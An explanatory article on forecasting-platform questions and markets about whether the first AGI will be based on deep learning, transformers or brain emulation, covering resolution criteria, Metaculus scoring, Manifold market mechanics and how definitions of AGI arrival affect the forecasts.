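# Forecasting-platform questions on the architecture and methods behind the first general AI systems

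## What do these questions ask, and what does a reader need to know first?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Since 2016, users of the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and of the discussion forum LessWrong have estimated how likely developers are to build the first one by simulating a human brain, by extending today's language models, or by a method nobody has found yet. The date of the first AGI matters to these questions mainly because nobody can settle them until it exists.

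In November 2024, the combined forecast of 267 people on Metaculus put the chance of YES at 95% on Matthew Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* On 23 February 2026, the price on Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* implied a 44% chance of YES. These forecasts look hard to reconcile because transformers are the best-known product of deep learning and the basis of most leading AI systems.

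A 44% chance that the first AGI is a transformer is consistent with a 95% chance that it comes out of deep learning, because every transformer is a deep-learning system but many deep-learning systems are not transformers. For the same reason, the probability for transformers cannot consistently exceed the probability for deep learning. Together, the two forecasts imply a 51% chance that the first AGI comes out of deep learning but is not a transformer, and a 5% chance that it comes from outside deep learning. If it does come from deep learning, the chance that it is a transformer is 0.44/0.95, or about 46%.

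### The categories, from widest to narrowest

The widest category covers every method that results in a computer program, including brain emulation (running a detailed simulation of a particular human brain) and systems with rules written by hand, such as a classic chess program. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, lists emulation among the alternatives to deep learning that might be safer, because an emulation would by definition resemble human cognition more closely.

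Deep learning is part of that category. It is the training of neural networks that have many layers of simple units. A neural network is a large formula, and each unit in it multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. For example, a network for recognising handwritten digits takes in the brightness of every pixel and produces ten scores, one for each digit. If it gives its highest score to 7 when the image shows a 1, the training program works out which direction of change in each weight would have reduced the error, and moves each weight slightly that way. This method is called gradient descent. After many thousands of images, the weights enable the network to recognise digits without a programmer having written rules for doing so.

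Transformers, which date from 2017, are a family of deep networks whose distinguishing operation is self-attention. To process the sentence "Maria dropped the keys in the snow and never found them" well, a network has to link "them" to "keys". Self-attention computes a relevance score between the position of "them" and each position it can draw on, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the information at those positions. If "keys" gets a share of 0.8, the network's updated version of "them" consists mostly of information about keys. A transformer stacks many layers of this operation, with ordinary layers of units in between.

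Recurrent networks and state-space networks such as Mamba process a sequence by keeping a running summary of fixed size and updating it at each step, whereas a transformer can look back at any earlier part of the sequence. Under the Manifold market's rules, a network that relies mainly on a running summary is not a transformer. It is still deep learning, so it falls into the 51% between the two forecasts.

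A large language model (LLM) is a large neural network that developers train first to predict text. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The essay *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* emphasizes that such a model has only a stream of tokens without context and the knowledge stored in its fixed weights during training, unless someone connects it to an outside source. Almost all LLMs are transformers, but developers have also built language models from state-space layers, and hybrid models that mix those layers with self-attention.

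The model usually runs inside a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives it tools, memory or a loop in which to act. A coding scaffold might pass a bug report to the model, run the code the model writes, return the error messages and repeat until the tests pass. Scaffolds can make a system hard to categorize. If the first AGI is an LLM plus a great deal of surrounding software, someone will have to decide whether its method was "an LLM".

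### Why anyone asks

Much of today's safety research assumes that the first AGI will resemble today's systems. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), states this assumption and considers two ways it could fail. If progress under the current paradigm stalls, the plan loses relevance, but this does little harm because dangerous capabilities would also arrive slowly. If a new paradigm replaces the current one, DeepMind's researchers expect that many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate" and that they would have to fundamentally rethink their approach.

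Forecasts based on trend lines depend on the same assumption. The DeepMind researchers cite estimates that the computation in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and that from 2012 to 2023 the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. These estimates come from deep-learning systems, so they would be of little use in predicting when a brain emulation might work.

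DeepMind defines the current paradigm as scaling up computation and data, using them for learning and search, and developing algorithms that make both more efficient. This definition includes scaffolds and tool use, and it does not require self-attention. An AGI that used Mamba-style layers could therefore resolve Manifold's question against transformers and still fit DeepMind's assumption. Barnett's 95% is the more relevant of the two numbers for a safety planner.

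The leading architecture has also changed before within deep learning. In image recognition, according to the DeepMind plan, transformers overtook the older convolutional networks only once the training data had grown well beyond the million images of ImageNet, a standard collection. This is some reason to give transformers a lower probability than deep learning, but it doesn't show how much lower.

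### How Metaculus produces a forecast

Metaculus users forecast by setting a slider to a probability rather than by betting. The site combines their answers into the community prediction, a median that gives newer forecasts more weight. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the site keeps only each user's latest forecast, orders the forecasts from oldest to newest, and weights them by position. The weight grows with *e* raised to the square root of the position, so with 270 forecasters, the newest 20 or so carry half the total weight. By default, a forecast lapses after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the user reaffirms it, so a forecast on a question open for eighty years can count for eight years without being reaffirmed.

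A median does not show how much forecasters disagree. In October 2024, Barnett's question had 267 forecasters, with a median of 95% and a mean of 84.8%. The gap would be about that size if roughly one forecaster in ten answered 0% and everyone else answered 95%. The true spread is presumably smoother, but a minority clearly gave probabilities much lower than the median.

Metaculus scores forecasts with a logarithmic rule, so users do best on average by reporting what they believe. Its Baseline score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability the user gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and certainty in the right answer scores 100. A forecast of 95% scores about +93 if the answer is YES and −332 if it is NO. Someone who believes 95% can expect +71 on average from saying so, but only +65 from exaggerating to 99%. The site averages these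 scores over the whole life of a question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site also computes a Peer score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question and always sums to zero across forecasters.

Any logged-in user can propose a question. Moderators choose which questions to publish and help edit them. The site's administrators, not the question's author, later decide the answer using the resolution criteria, which are the written rules for settling the question. If the background text conflicts with the criteria, the criteria take precedence.

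If a question's rules don't settle the answer, Metaculus can cancel it in two ways, both of which leave forecasters without a score. It resolves the question as Ambiguous when the facts are too unclear, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question didn't provide for them. For example, a question about architecture might resolve as Ambiguous if a company announced an AGI but kept its architecture secret. Annulment would be more likely if the company published everything and the design fitted none of the written definitions.

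### How Manifold produces a price

Manifold is a prediction market that runs on play money, called mana (M), which users cannot convert to cash. New users start with M1,000. A YES share pays M1 if the market resolves YES and nothing if it resolves NO, so its price can be read as an estimate of the probability of YES. At 44%, a YES share costs about M0.44. A trader who believes the true chance is 60% expects to gain about M0.16 per share, and buying shares pushes the price up.

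According to Manifold's *FAQ*, a bet is matched first with any other user's standing offer at that price, and then with an automated market maker, a pool of shares that is always available to trade against. An older document, Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, describes how the pool sets the price. Each mana bet creates one YES share and one NO share. The trader receives shares of the chosen kind, and the pool keeps the rest, in amounts that hold a weighted average of its YES and NO stocks constant. In the simplest case, the product of the two stocks stays constant. For example, a pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares implies a probability of 50%. Ignoring fees, a bet of 50 mana on YES raises both stocks to 150, and the trader then receives 83 YES shares, which returns the product to 10,000 and moves the price to 69%. If the pool had held 1,000 shares of each kind, the same bet would have moved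 the price only to 52%.

One person can move a small Manifold market a long way, especially if they are confident and have a large balance. The transformer market fell from 51% to 44% in three weeks, a change that could happen without anyone learning anything new about transformers. A single user, however confident, has a harder time shifting a Metaculus median.

Anyone can create a Manifold market, and the creator normally resolves it and can use personal judgement in doing so. Moderators step in when a creator blatantly gets the answer wrong or disappears. If the criteria are open to interpretation and the creator can't be reached, Manifold's guidance calls for three moderators to agree unanimously on an answer. If they don't, they resolve the market N/A, which cancels it. Traders then get their mana back, and anyone who had already sold at a profit loses that profit.

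Only moderators and staff can now use N/A, and Manifold tells creators not to count on it, but the transformer market's rules say it will resolve N/A if no AGI arrives by 2049. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a user's post on the site, defends cancelling a market when its rules announce this in advance, as these do. For muddled outcomes, the post recommends resolving to a percentage instead. If an event three-quarters happened, for example, each YES share would pay M0.75.

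### A trigger and a test of method

Questions about the first AGI's method have two parts. The first is the AGI trigger, the event that counts as the arrival of the first AGI. The second is a test of that system's method. For example, Manifold's *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?* uses the trigger from a separate Manifold question and adds a test of whether a transformer-like network is the system's "main cognitive component".

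The forecast is then a conditional probability, the chance of a given method if the trigger occurs. N/A is what makes a market price behave this way. Let *q* be the chance that AGI arrives in time, *t* the chance that it is a transformer if it does arrive, and *p* the price of a YES share. If no AGI comes, the trader gets *p* back and is no worse off. If one comes, the trader gains *t* − *p* on average. The expected profit is *q*(*t* − *p*), which is zero when *p* equals *t*, however likely or unlikely AGI itself may be. A trader who thinks AGI improbable before 2049 therefore has no reason to sell the transformer market down. (Metaculus has a format for the same purpose, the conditional pair, in which it annuls whichever branch did not come about.)

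Some markets don't follow this pattern. The robotic-AGI market resolves NO if no good evidence of a transformer-like robotic AGI has appeared before 2100, even if nobody has built a robotic AGI at all. Its price should therefore be near *q* × *t*. A trader who gives 80% to arrival and 60% to the method should pay M0.48, well below the conditional figure. Manifold's *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?* differs more, because it is about whether any LLM could in principle be an AGI, regardless of what the first AGI turns out to be. Its price was 60% when 91 users had traded on it, compared with 44% for transformers. The higher price doesn't violate the nesting, because an LLM could be capable of AGI even if the first AGI is something else.

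The trigger also limits how far the two opening forecasts, 95% and 44%, can be compared, because forecasters on the two sites may have had different machines in mind. The 44% applies only if AGI arrives before Manifold's cut-off, and the market relies on another market, which it doesn't name, to determine the "first AGI". The most likely candidate is Manifold's *AGI When?*, which has the same 2049 rule. Its trigger is an AI that can pass a long, adversarial Turing test, in which expert judges converse with it and try to tell it from a human. A robot that had to handle physical work might meet its own test years later, with a different design.

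## When would these questions say that the first AGI has arrived?

The transformer and robotic-AGI markets both use another question to determine when AGI has arrived, so their forecasts depend on rules that traders may not have read. Two date questions that opened on Metaculus in 2020 show how detailed such rules can be. Commentators often quote the medians of both as AGI forecasts, although one covers only "weakly general" AI.

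### The "weakly general" question

The Metaculus user Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when developers would announce a single system with four abilities, all within easy reach of a typical college-educated person:

- It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges tried to tell chatbots from people.
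- It scores at least 90% on a Winograd-type test, which consists of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy. Change "big" to "small" and "it" becomes the suitcase.
- It matches the 75th percentile of human students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working only from images of the pages.
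- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms, within the equivalent of 100 hours of real-time play.

The game is hard for a program that learns by trying random moves and repeating whatever earns points. A player has to get down ladders and past a skull to reach a key before scoring any points, so such a program has almost nothing to learn from. The 100-hour limit makes this a test of learning speed as well as skill. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours comes to 21.6 million frames, about a ninth of the 200 million that Atari researchers commonly allow.

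A public demonstration can settle the question, as can a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system meets the criteria. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. An older copy of the rules, Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), also allowed no more than nine SAT exams in the training data. Metaculus has since dropped that limit, which outsiders could hardly have checked.

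By February 2026, the game seemed to be the only requirement left. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT. Blockchain.News cautions that independent confirmation varies from test to test. These are also three different OpenAI models, and the question requires one system to do everything, though a newer model could presumably pass all three tests.

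The Turing test is the most doubtful of the three passes. Traders on Manifold cite an experiment in which participants took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but each conversation lasted only five minutes. One trader added that judges who can't tell the difference should guess at random, which would give 50%. On that view, 73% reflects poor judging as well as good imitation.

The Loebner Prize contest was last held in 2019, so its silver medal can't settle whether AGI has arrived, either. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) attracted five forecasters, whose median was July 2031. It closed in March 2025 and then resolved as Ambiguous, probably because the contest had ended. The weakly general question can still resolve because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal, but someone will have to decide which tests qualify.

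### The "general" question

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened seven months after the weaker question. Its tasks need only be possible for "at least some humans", which allows much harder ones:

- The system reliably passes a two-hour Turing test that includes text, images and audio. The test is adversarial, and the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants. A single pass is enough if Metaculus's administrators think the test well designed.
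- Given a suitable robot body and human-readable instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, on its own.
- It averages at least 90% across all subjects in a question-and-answer exam by the researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS, another collection from Hendrycks's group, with one answer per problem instead of the best of several.

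These rules have changed too. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that mirrors the Metaculus question, gives an older version that also required the system to score 75% in every subject of the exam. The copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, from March 2026, requires only the 90% average. Under the older rule, a bad answer key in one subject could have kept a system from qualifying as the first AGI. The criteria are now slightly easier to meet, so forecasts from 2021 and 2026 aren't quite about the same event.

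Some people doubt that passing all these tests would be enough for a system to deserve the name AGI. In April 2026, the price on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* implied a 76% chance that a system could pass without deserving the name. The market's creator worries about a rigid model that passes every test but can't develop new capabilities for itself. When the Metaculus question resolves, the creator will consider whether the system that passed has a fundamental limitation that would stop it from doing things like running a company or developing a medicine, or whether it just needs more computing power. The market will resolve YES if calling the system AGI seems absurd.

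Only seven people had traded, and they were predicting one person's reaction, so the 76% is weak evidence. The worry is still reasonable, because three of the four tests cover conversation, exam questions and short programming problems, and none requires a system to pursue a project for months. The question may also be too strict, because an AI that could do every office job would fail if it couldn't assemble the Ferrari.

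### What "unified" rules out

Both Metaculus questions require a single "unified" system. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or report its progress while it plays the game or builds the car. According to the rules, this requirement is meant to exclude a machine "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one of the listed tasks, not to add a test of introspection.

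The clause has kept the weaker question open longer than some people think it should. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* treats the question as resolved in spirit since 2020, mainly because of GPT-3 and Agent57, a Google DeepMind program that plays Atari games. Someone could have connected the two in an afternoon with a switch that sent text to one and game frames to the other, but the clause is meant to exclude that kind of machine.

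A hybrid model should satisfy the clause, because its developers train all the layers together and every task passes through all of them. The clause therefore doesn't help settle whether a hybrid counts as a transformer.

It is less clear whether a system that relies on a scaffold would count. In September 2026, the AGI Society, an organisation of researchers, reviewed the evidence on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without written instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard test software and 99.9% with a scaffold, an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The adapter held no knowledge specific to the puzzles. The "unified" clause would probably allow it, because the clause excludes parts specialised to particular tasks and sets no limit on the number of parts.

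A harder case is a language model that uses its 100 hours of play to write and train a small network for Montezuma's Revenge, and then lets that network play. That network is as specialised as Agent57, but a general system built it without help and could do the same for another game. The written rules don't settle this, so the author and the two experts would probably have to decide.

The robot in the stronger question raises the same problem. Suppose a language model reads the Ferrari instructions and plans the assembly, while a separately trained network moves the arms. The pair looks like one system applicable to many problems if that network can handle most objects, but it looks cobbled together if the developers trained the network only on Ferrari kits.

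The clause also happens to make the questions about method easier to answer. Without it, the first AGI might be a bundle of programs with several architectures, and "Was it a transformer?" would have no clear answer. The clause excludes such a bundle in favor of a later, more unified system. The AGI Society gives a real example of abilities that belong to different systems. OpenAI reported that an internal model more capable than Astra had generated its proposed proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had then formalized and verified the result. The society argues that nobody should credit Astra with the work of both models.

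### Where the two questions stand

Neither date question appears to have resolved by December 2026. The latest available Metaculus medians, from mid-2026, were 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system (about 1,800 forecasters) and 8 November 2030 for the general one (about 1,900).

The weaker question's median has moved little, although supposedly only the Atari game requirement remains unmet. Metaculus had it at 19 April 2027 in August 2025, with 1,674 forecasters, and Anthony's question page showed 17 October 2027 at the end of October 2025. In mid-2026 the forecast put a 25% probability on dates before 23 September 2026, which has now passed. If forecasters removed those dates and changed nothing else, the new median would be the old 62.5th percentile (25% plus half of the remaining 75%), which falls between September 2027 and the old upper quartile of November 2029.

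Part of the delay may come from labs' lack of interest in running the test. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels, so learning an unfamiliar game quickly no longer looks out of reach. Montezuma's Revenge also requires well-timed jumps, so this result doesn't count as passing. But a lab gains little from having its system explore 24 rooms of a 1980s game, and the date keeps moving later until a lab does so or declares that its system could.

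The general question has moved more. Its Metaculus median was 4 April 2030 in February 2025, from 1,499 forecasters, and June 2033 by the end of October 2025. Longterm Wiki's copy shows September 2032 in mid-March 2026, before the median moved back to November 2030. The middle half of the mid-2026 forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036, so forecasters still disagree widely or are individually very unsure.

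### Other triggers

In the transformer market, the first AGI is whichever model causes the linked question to resolve, and the market has no list of tests of its own. If that question is *AGI When?*, the model only has to pass a difficult Turing test. There is no requirement for a robot, an exam or a unified system. Manifold describes the criteria as a draft and refers for guidance to a Metaculus question by Barnett and to a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on Long Bets, a site for public wagers.

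*AGI When?* resolves to the year in which a system capable of passing the test first exists, which makes that system hard to identify. If a committee holds the first proper test in 2029 and the newest model passes, an older model with a different architecture might have passed in 2027 had anyone tested it. Traders doubt that anyone has planned a test other than the one Long Bets seems committed to holding in 2029. One trader thought the best chance of a resolution was for Kurzweil or Kapor to concede without a test. A concession might settle the year without identifying a model.

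Another trader argued that developers will never train an AI to lie well enough to pass, because it would have to convince experts that it has a body and a childhood. If so, the trigger could come years after machines overtake people at most cognitive work. That would leave more time for another architecture to replace the transformer.

Barnett's robotic-AGI market requires stronger proof. The winner must be a single, unified system that is "clearly, credibly, and near-uncontroversially documented" to meet the criteria of another linked question. This should prevent a premature resolution, but it could also lead the market to count the wrong system as first. If one company's robot met all the criteria in 2032 but critics disputed the evidence until 2034, a rival's better-documented robot could win in 2033.

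The definition that LessWrong users forecast on in November 2020 describes a unified system that at least matches any human's ability at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks, but it doesn't include a test. Taken literally, the system has to equal the best tax lawyer at tax law and the best chemist at planning a synthesis. This is far above the standard in either Metaculus question, although a system could meet it without doing any physical tasks.

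A more recent trigger, used in Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, is a score above 95% under a definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. They compare an AI with a well-educated adult in ten equally weighted areas of cognition, and they gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 58%. A system that fails one area completely can't score above 90%, so the trigger excludes any architecture that completely lacks ability in one area.

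Some question creators let other people decide what counts as AGI. The creator of Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says* runs a poll every January, and the question resolves once more than half of the respondents agree that AGI existed in the previous year. The creator uses a poll on the reasoning that nobody knows which definition people will converge on. This could work well for a date, but a majority might agree that AGI existed in 2029 without agreeing on which system it was.

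Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required both that the Metaculus criteria be met and that industry experts agree. One trader refused to bet on those terms, saying that "industry experts" are biased. Other markets rely on announcements. Manifold's *Will AGI AI be released after 2027* accepts peer-reviewed publications and credible announcements from major labs. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* requires that someone has "created and publicly announced" a system that fits a loose description of general intelligence. It stood at 29% with 249 traders in April 2026.

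In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) notes that OpenAI made no official declaration and interprets Brockman's remarks as a claim about the start of an era.

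Under the Metaculus rules, these statements don't count. Huang's company didn't develop Astra, and Brockman didn't claim that it could build a model Ferrari or explore 24 rooms. Under the looser rules, a lenient creator could have accepted Brockman's statement as the announcement. Astra would then be the first AGI, and any method question tied to that market would depend on what OpenAI has disclosed about Astra's design.

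### How the trigger changes the forecast for a method

The same forecasters can give very different answers when the definition of AGI changes. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports on a 2022 tournament that included superforecasters, people with a strong record on shorter-run questions. They gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI", defined by criteria much like those of Metaculus's general question, would exist by 2060. In a follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 under a stricter definition, which required cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that transforms the world comparably. These forecasts are old and their dates now look late, but the gap between them is large.

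A later trigger can affect which method the first AGI uses, because developers have more time to find something new. Suppose a forecaster thinks that an AGI that arrives by the end of 2030 has an 80% chance of being a transformer, and that a later one has a 30% chance. If the trigger has a 50% chance of occurring by the end of 2030, the overall chance of a transformer is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%. With an easier trigger that has an 80% chance of occurring by then, the same views about technology give 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%.

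The 80% and 30% are made up, but the arrival odds are close to real ones. In mid-2026, the Metaculus forecast was slightly more than 50% for the general system arriving before the end of 2030, and more than 75% for the weakly general one. Someone with those invented views should therefore give a noticeably higher chance of a transformer if the weaker question determines when AGI has arrived.

The example keeps the 80% and 30% fixed when the trigger changes, but in practice they could change too. A test that includes a robot may favour different designs from a test done entirely by typing, even in the same year. The robotic-AGI market stood at 31% with eight traders, compared with 44% for the transformer market. The lower figure is consistent with a later, more physical trigger. But the robotic market also resolves NO if no robotic AGI appears by 2100, and it defines a transformer differently,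 so we can't attribute the 13-point gap to the trigger alone.

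## How do the questions separate deep learning from brain emulation and other routes?

Metaculus users first forecast the method behind human-level AI in November 2016. The question, *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, is about whether brain emulation, which means copying human brains, will be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence. Its background text starts from *The Age of Em* (2016), in which the economist Robin Hanson supposes that brain emulations, or "ems", exist and uses standard theories from the physical and social sciences to work out what their world would look like. Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that an em's makers would copy how each type of brain cell processes signals, without having to understand the brain's higher levels.

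The question resolves YES if someone creates a "viable" emulated human ("functioning, lasting, sane, etc.") before any other human-level digital intelligence exists. The emulation must directly simulate the connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, in as much physical detail as proves necessary. Nobody knew how much detail that would be, and according to the background text, the computing requirements span many orders of magnitude depending on it.

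A simulation that produced a few seconds of plausible brain activity and then collapsed into noise wouldn't count. But the rules don't specify how long an emulation has to last or who would judge its sanity. They also set no minimum speed, so an emulated person who needed a year of computing to experience a day could apparently count. An AGI developed from an emulated mouse brain wouldn't count, because it isn't an emulated human.

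The standard for a rival is vaguer. It must equal or surpass "most or all core human cognitive capabilities", and a rival could reach "most" years before it reaches "all". If the administrator accepts "most", the question might already resolve NO because of a system like GPT-6 Astra. Requiring "all" would give emulation more time, since the question could stay open until a rival can do what today's models still do badly.

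### What the 2018 edit changed

The question would originally have resolved NO if neither an emulation nor any other human-level digital intelligence had appeared before 1 January 2060. An edit on 20 October 2018 changed that resolution to Ambiguous, so forecasters get no score in that case.

The edit turned the forecast into a conditional probability, as the N/A rule does for Manifold's transformer market. Under Metaculus's logarithmic scoring, the chance that anything arrives before 2060 now affects how much a forecaster can expect to gain or lose, but not which forecast is best. Someone who gave 50% to arrival and 4% to emulation given arrival should have answered 2% before the edit and 4% after it. Forecasts from before and after October 2018 therefore shouldn't be treated as a single trend. Some users may also have left their old answers in place.

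The edited question still excludes a first AGI that arrives in 2060 or later, which matters if emulation needs more time than other routes. Stewart created a Manifold market on emulation with a different condition, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* One trader there gave emulation about a 3% chance of arriving before any other type of AGI, but only about a 1% chance of doing so by 2053.

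Suppose this trader also gives 79% to some other AGI arriving first by 2053 and 20% to neither arriving by then. (Both numbers are invented.) If we ignore the seven years between the two deadlines, the trader's answer to the Metaculus question should be 1% under the old rule and 1/80, or 1.25%, under the new one. Both are well below 3% because in most of the futures where emulation comes first, it arrives after the deadline.

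The same trader should give a higher probability in Stewart's market. It excludes futures in which another AGI comes first, which leaves 1% for YES and 20% for NO, so the probability of YES is about 5%. The condition still confused people. Stewart had described it as no AGI existing before 2053, and the trader asked what would happen if an emulation came first and another AGI followed before the deadline. Taken literally, the condition would then fail. Stewart decided that the market would resolve YES as soon as an emulation existed, and offered to reimburse the trader if the wording had misled them.

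### Hanson's bets on emulation

Matthew Barnett and Robin Hanson have a bet on whether brain emulations ("ems") will come before "de novo" AGI, which developers build from scratch instead of copying a brain. Barnett posted the Metaculus question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and users gave Hanson a 3% chance as of October 2024. A copy of the question from that month omits the bet's stake and odds and the definition of an em. Its topic tags include the S&P 500, an index of American shares, so the payout may depend on the stock market.

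Hanson's separate bet with Joshua Fox does work that way, and its terms are public. The loser pays whatever amount $3,000 invested in an S&P 500-like fund at the time of the bet has become worth. Hanson and Fox bet on which kind of AGI will dominate, not which will arrive first. Dominance is judged at the moment when AGIs first control more computing power than ordinary humans do, with human brains counted as computing power. Hanson wins if emulations control more of the AGIs' share at that point.

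Suppose a company builds an AGI from scratch in 2035, but it is so expensive that only a few copies ever run. Cheap emulations arrive in 2040 and control most of the AGIs' computing power when AGIs overtake humans in 2045. The Metaculus question would resolve NO, and Hanson would win his bet with Fox, although he would lose a bet on which arrived first.

Hanson later added a rule for mixed cases to the Fox bet. It uses a spectrum that runs from an emulation of the specific cell connections in one human brain to general algorithms of the sort that appear in AI journals. Whichever end is closer to the actual system decides the winner. A network that borrows a rough layout from the brain but learns everything else from data is clearly closer to the journal end. The rule is less useful for a system near the middle. The bet is void if it becomes too hard to tell whether the dominant AGIs are emulations,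 although both men agreed to tolerate modest ambiguity.

Hanson accepted even odds, which implies that he gave emulation at least a 50% chance if the bet isn't void. He argues that systems like bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes accumulate much detail that fits the detail of other systems around them, and that rebuilding such a system from scratch takes far more effort than adapting it. The human mind is one of the most intricate of these systems, and the world economy has adapted to it. Hanson therefore expected artificial minds that inherit this detail wholesale to have a large competitive advantage.

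Language models weaken Hanson's argument because they inherit a great deal of human detail without a brain scan. They get it from text, which records how people reason, negotiate, write contracts and fix software. Hanson may well be right that inheriting this detail works better than reinventing it, and still lose both bets.

Emulation also needs much more development. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* lists three capabilities it requires: recording brain activity, reconstructing the brain's wiring, and building a digital model from both. It forecasts that the first emulations of simple organisms, such as fruit flies or fish larvae, could arrive within years, but that emulating mice and humans would require an enormous investment. Developers of language models, by contrast, have already met most of the requirements in Metaculus's weakly general question.

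### What "based on deep learning" covers

Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* opened on 7 June 2020 and closes on 30 December 2099. By November 2025, it had 274 forecasters and 48 comments. Copies of its page from October 2024 and November 2025 omit the resolution criteria and the text of the comments. The title's ordinary meaning is enough to classify some designs, but the written criteria could classify them differently.

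An LLM that writes and runs conventional programs is the easiest design to classify. If asked to schedule a thousand deliveries, it might write a route-finding program, run it and report the result. The program contains no neural network, but the system is still based on deep learning because its ability to write this program, and a different one for the next problem, comes from weights that the developers trained by gradient descent.

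Some forecasters nevertheless treat program synthesis as a rival to deep learning. The Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* links to another market on a "Deep Learning vs Program Synthesis" bet between Tamay Besiroglu and Mike Knoop. Program synthesis means automatically constructing programs that meet a specification. It can be done by systematic search without any neural network, which is distinct from deep learning, but an LLM that writes programs combines the two.

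The classification is harder if the LLM writes a complete AI made of explicit rules, and that AI then passes the test for AGI without calling the LLM again. Deep learning produced this AI but is not part of it, and "based on" could refer either to how a system was made or to what it contains.

A many-layered network trained without gradient descent also fairly clearly counts as deep learning, because the usual definition requires the network to learn its weights but doesn't require a particular method. For example, developers could make a thousand copies of a network, change each copy's weights slightly at random, test them all, and move the original's weights in the directions that helped. Or each connection could adjust itself according to the activity of the two units it joins. The inventors of such a method might advertise it as the successor to deep learning, and criteria that specified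 gradient descent would exclude it.

Combining a neural network with symbolic search is a borderline case. A symbolic proof program applies exact rules of logic and looks for a sequence of steps that leads to the theorem. If 30 rules apply at every step, there are about 590 trillion possible sequences of ten steps. A neural network that has learned to pick out the three most promising rules each time cuts this to 59,049. The network makes it possible to find a proof in a reasonable time, and the rules guarantee that the proof is valid.

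Most people would probably say that a system combining neural networks with conventional search is based on deep learning, as they do of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. That description fits less well if a general system uses a neural network only to turn camera images and speech into symbols, and does all its planning and reasoning with rules that programmers wrote by hand. The system would need deep learning to process what it sees and hears, but it would be odd to say that deep learning had produced AGI, because the reasoner was the part that had been missing.

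These hybrids can sensibly be judged by which component supplies the general ability. This works when one component clearly supplies nearly all of it, but if removing either would leave a system that can do almost nothing, there is no obvious way to decide how much each contributes. Two reasonable administrators could then disagree about how to classify the system, even if its developers published every detail.

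Emulation causes a different problem, because one machine could count under both questions. A brain scan may show which neurons connect but not how strongly each one affects the next. Researchers could guess the connection strengths, run the simulation, and use gradient descent to adjust them until the simulated activity matches recordings from the brain. Networks that recognise handwritten digits are trained the same way, with the correct digit as the target instead of recorded brain activity.

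The result would satisfy the 2016 question if it were viable, because it directly simulates a human connectome. It is also closer to emulation on the Fox bet's spectrum, since its wiring comes from a particular brain and only the fitting method comes from AI journals. It is unclear whether it is "based on deep learning". It nearly fits the textbook definition, because it is a large neural network with weights tuned by gradient descent, but many forecasters surely thought of emulation as an alternative to deep learning when they gave their probabilities.

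A network that learned to imitate a person from recordings of speech and behaviour would be deep learning, not an emulation, because it could match what the person says without modelling their neurons. Asimov Press makes a similar distinction between emulators and simulators, noting that language models can finish a sentence as a human would.

Because of the overlap, the probabilities for emulation and deep learning don't have to add up to 100% or less. In November 2025 they stood at 1% and 95%. The remaining 4% would be the probability of everything else, such as hand-written rules, only if the categories excluded each other and both questions had the same trigger and deadline. The deadlines differ, and the categories may not exclude each other.

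### Why a YES says little about new ideas

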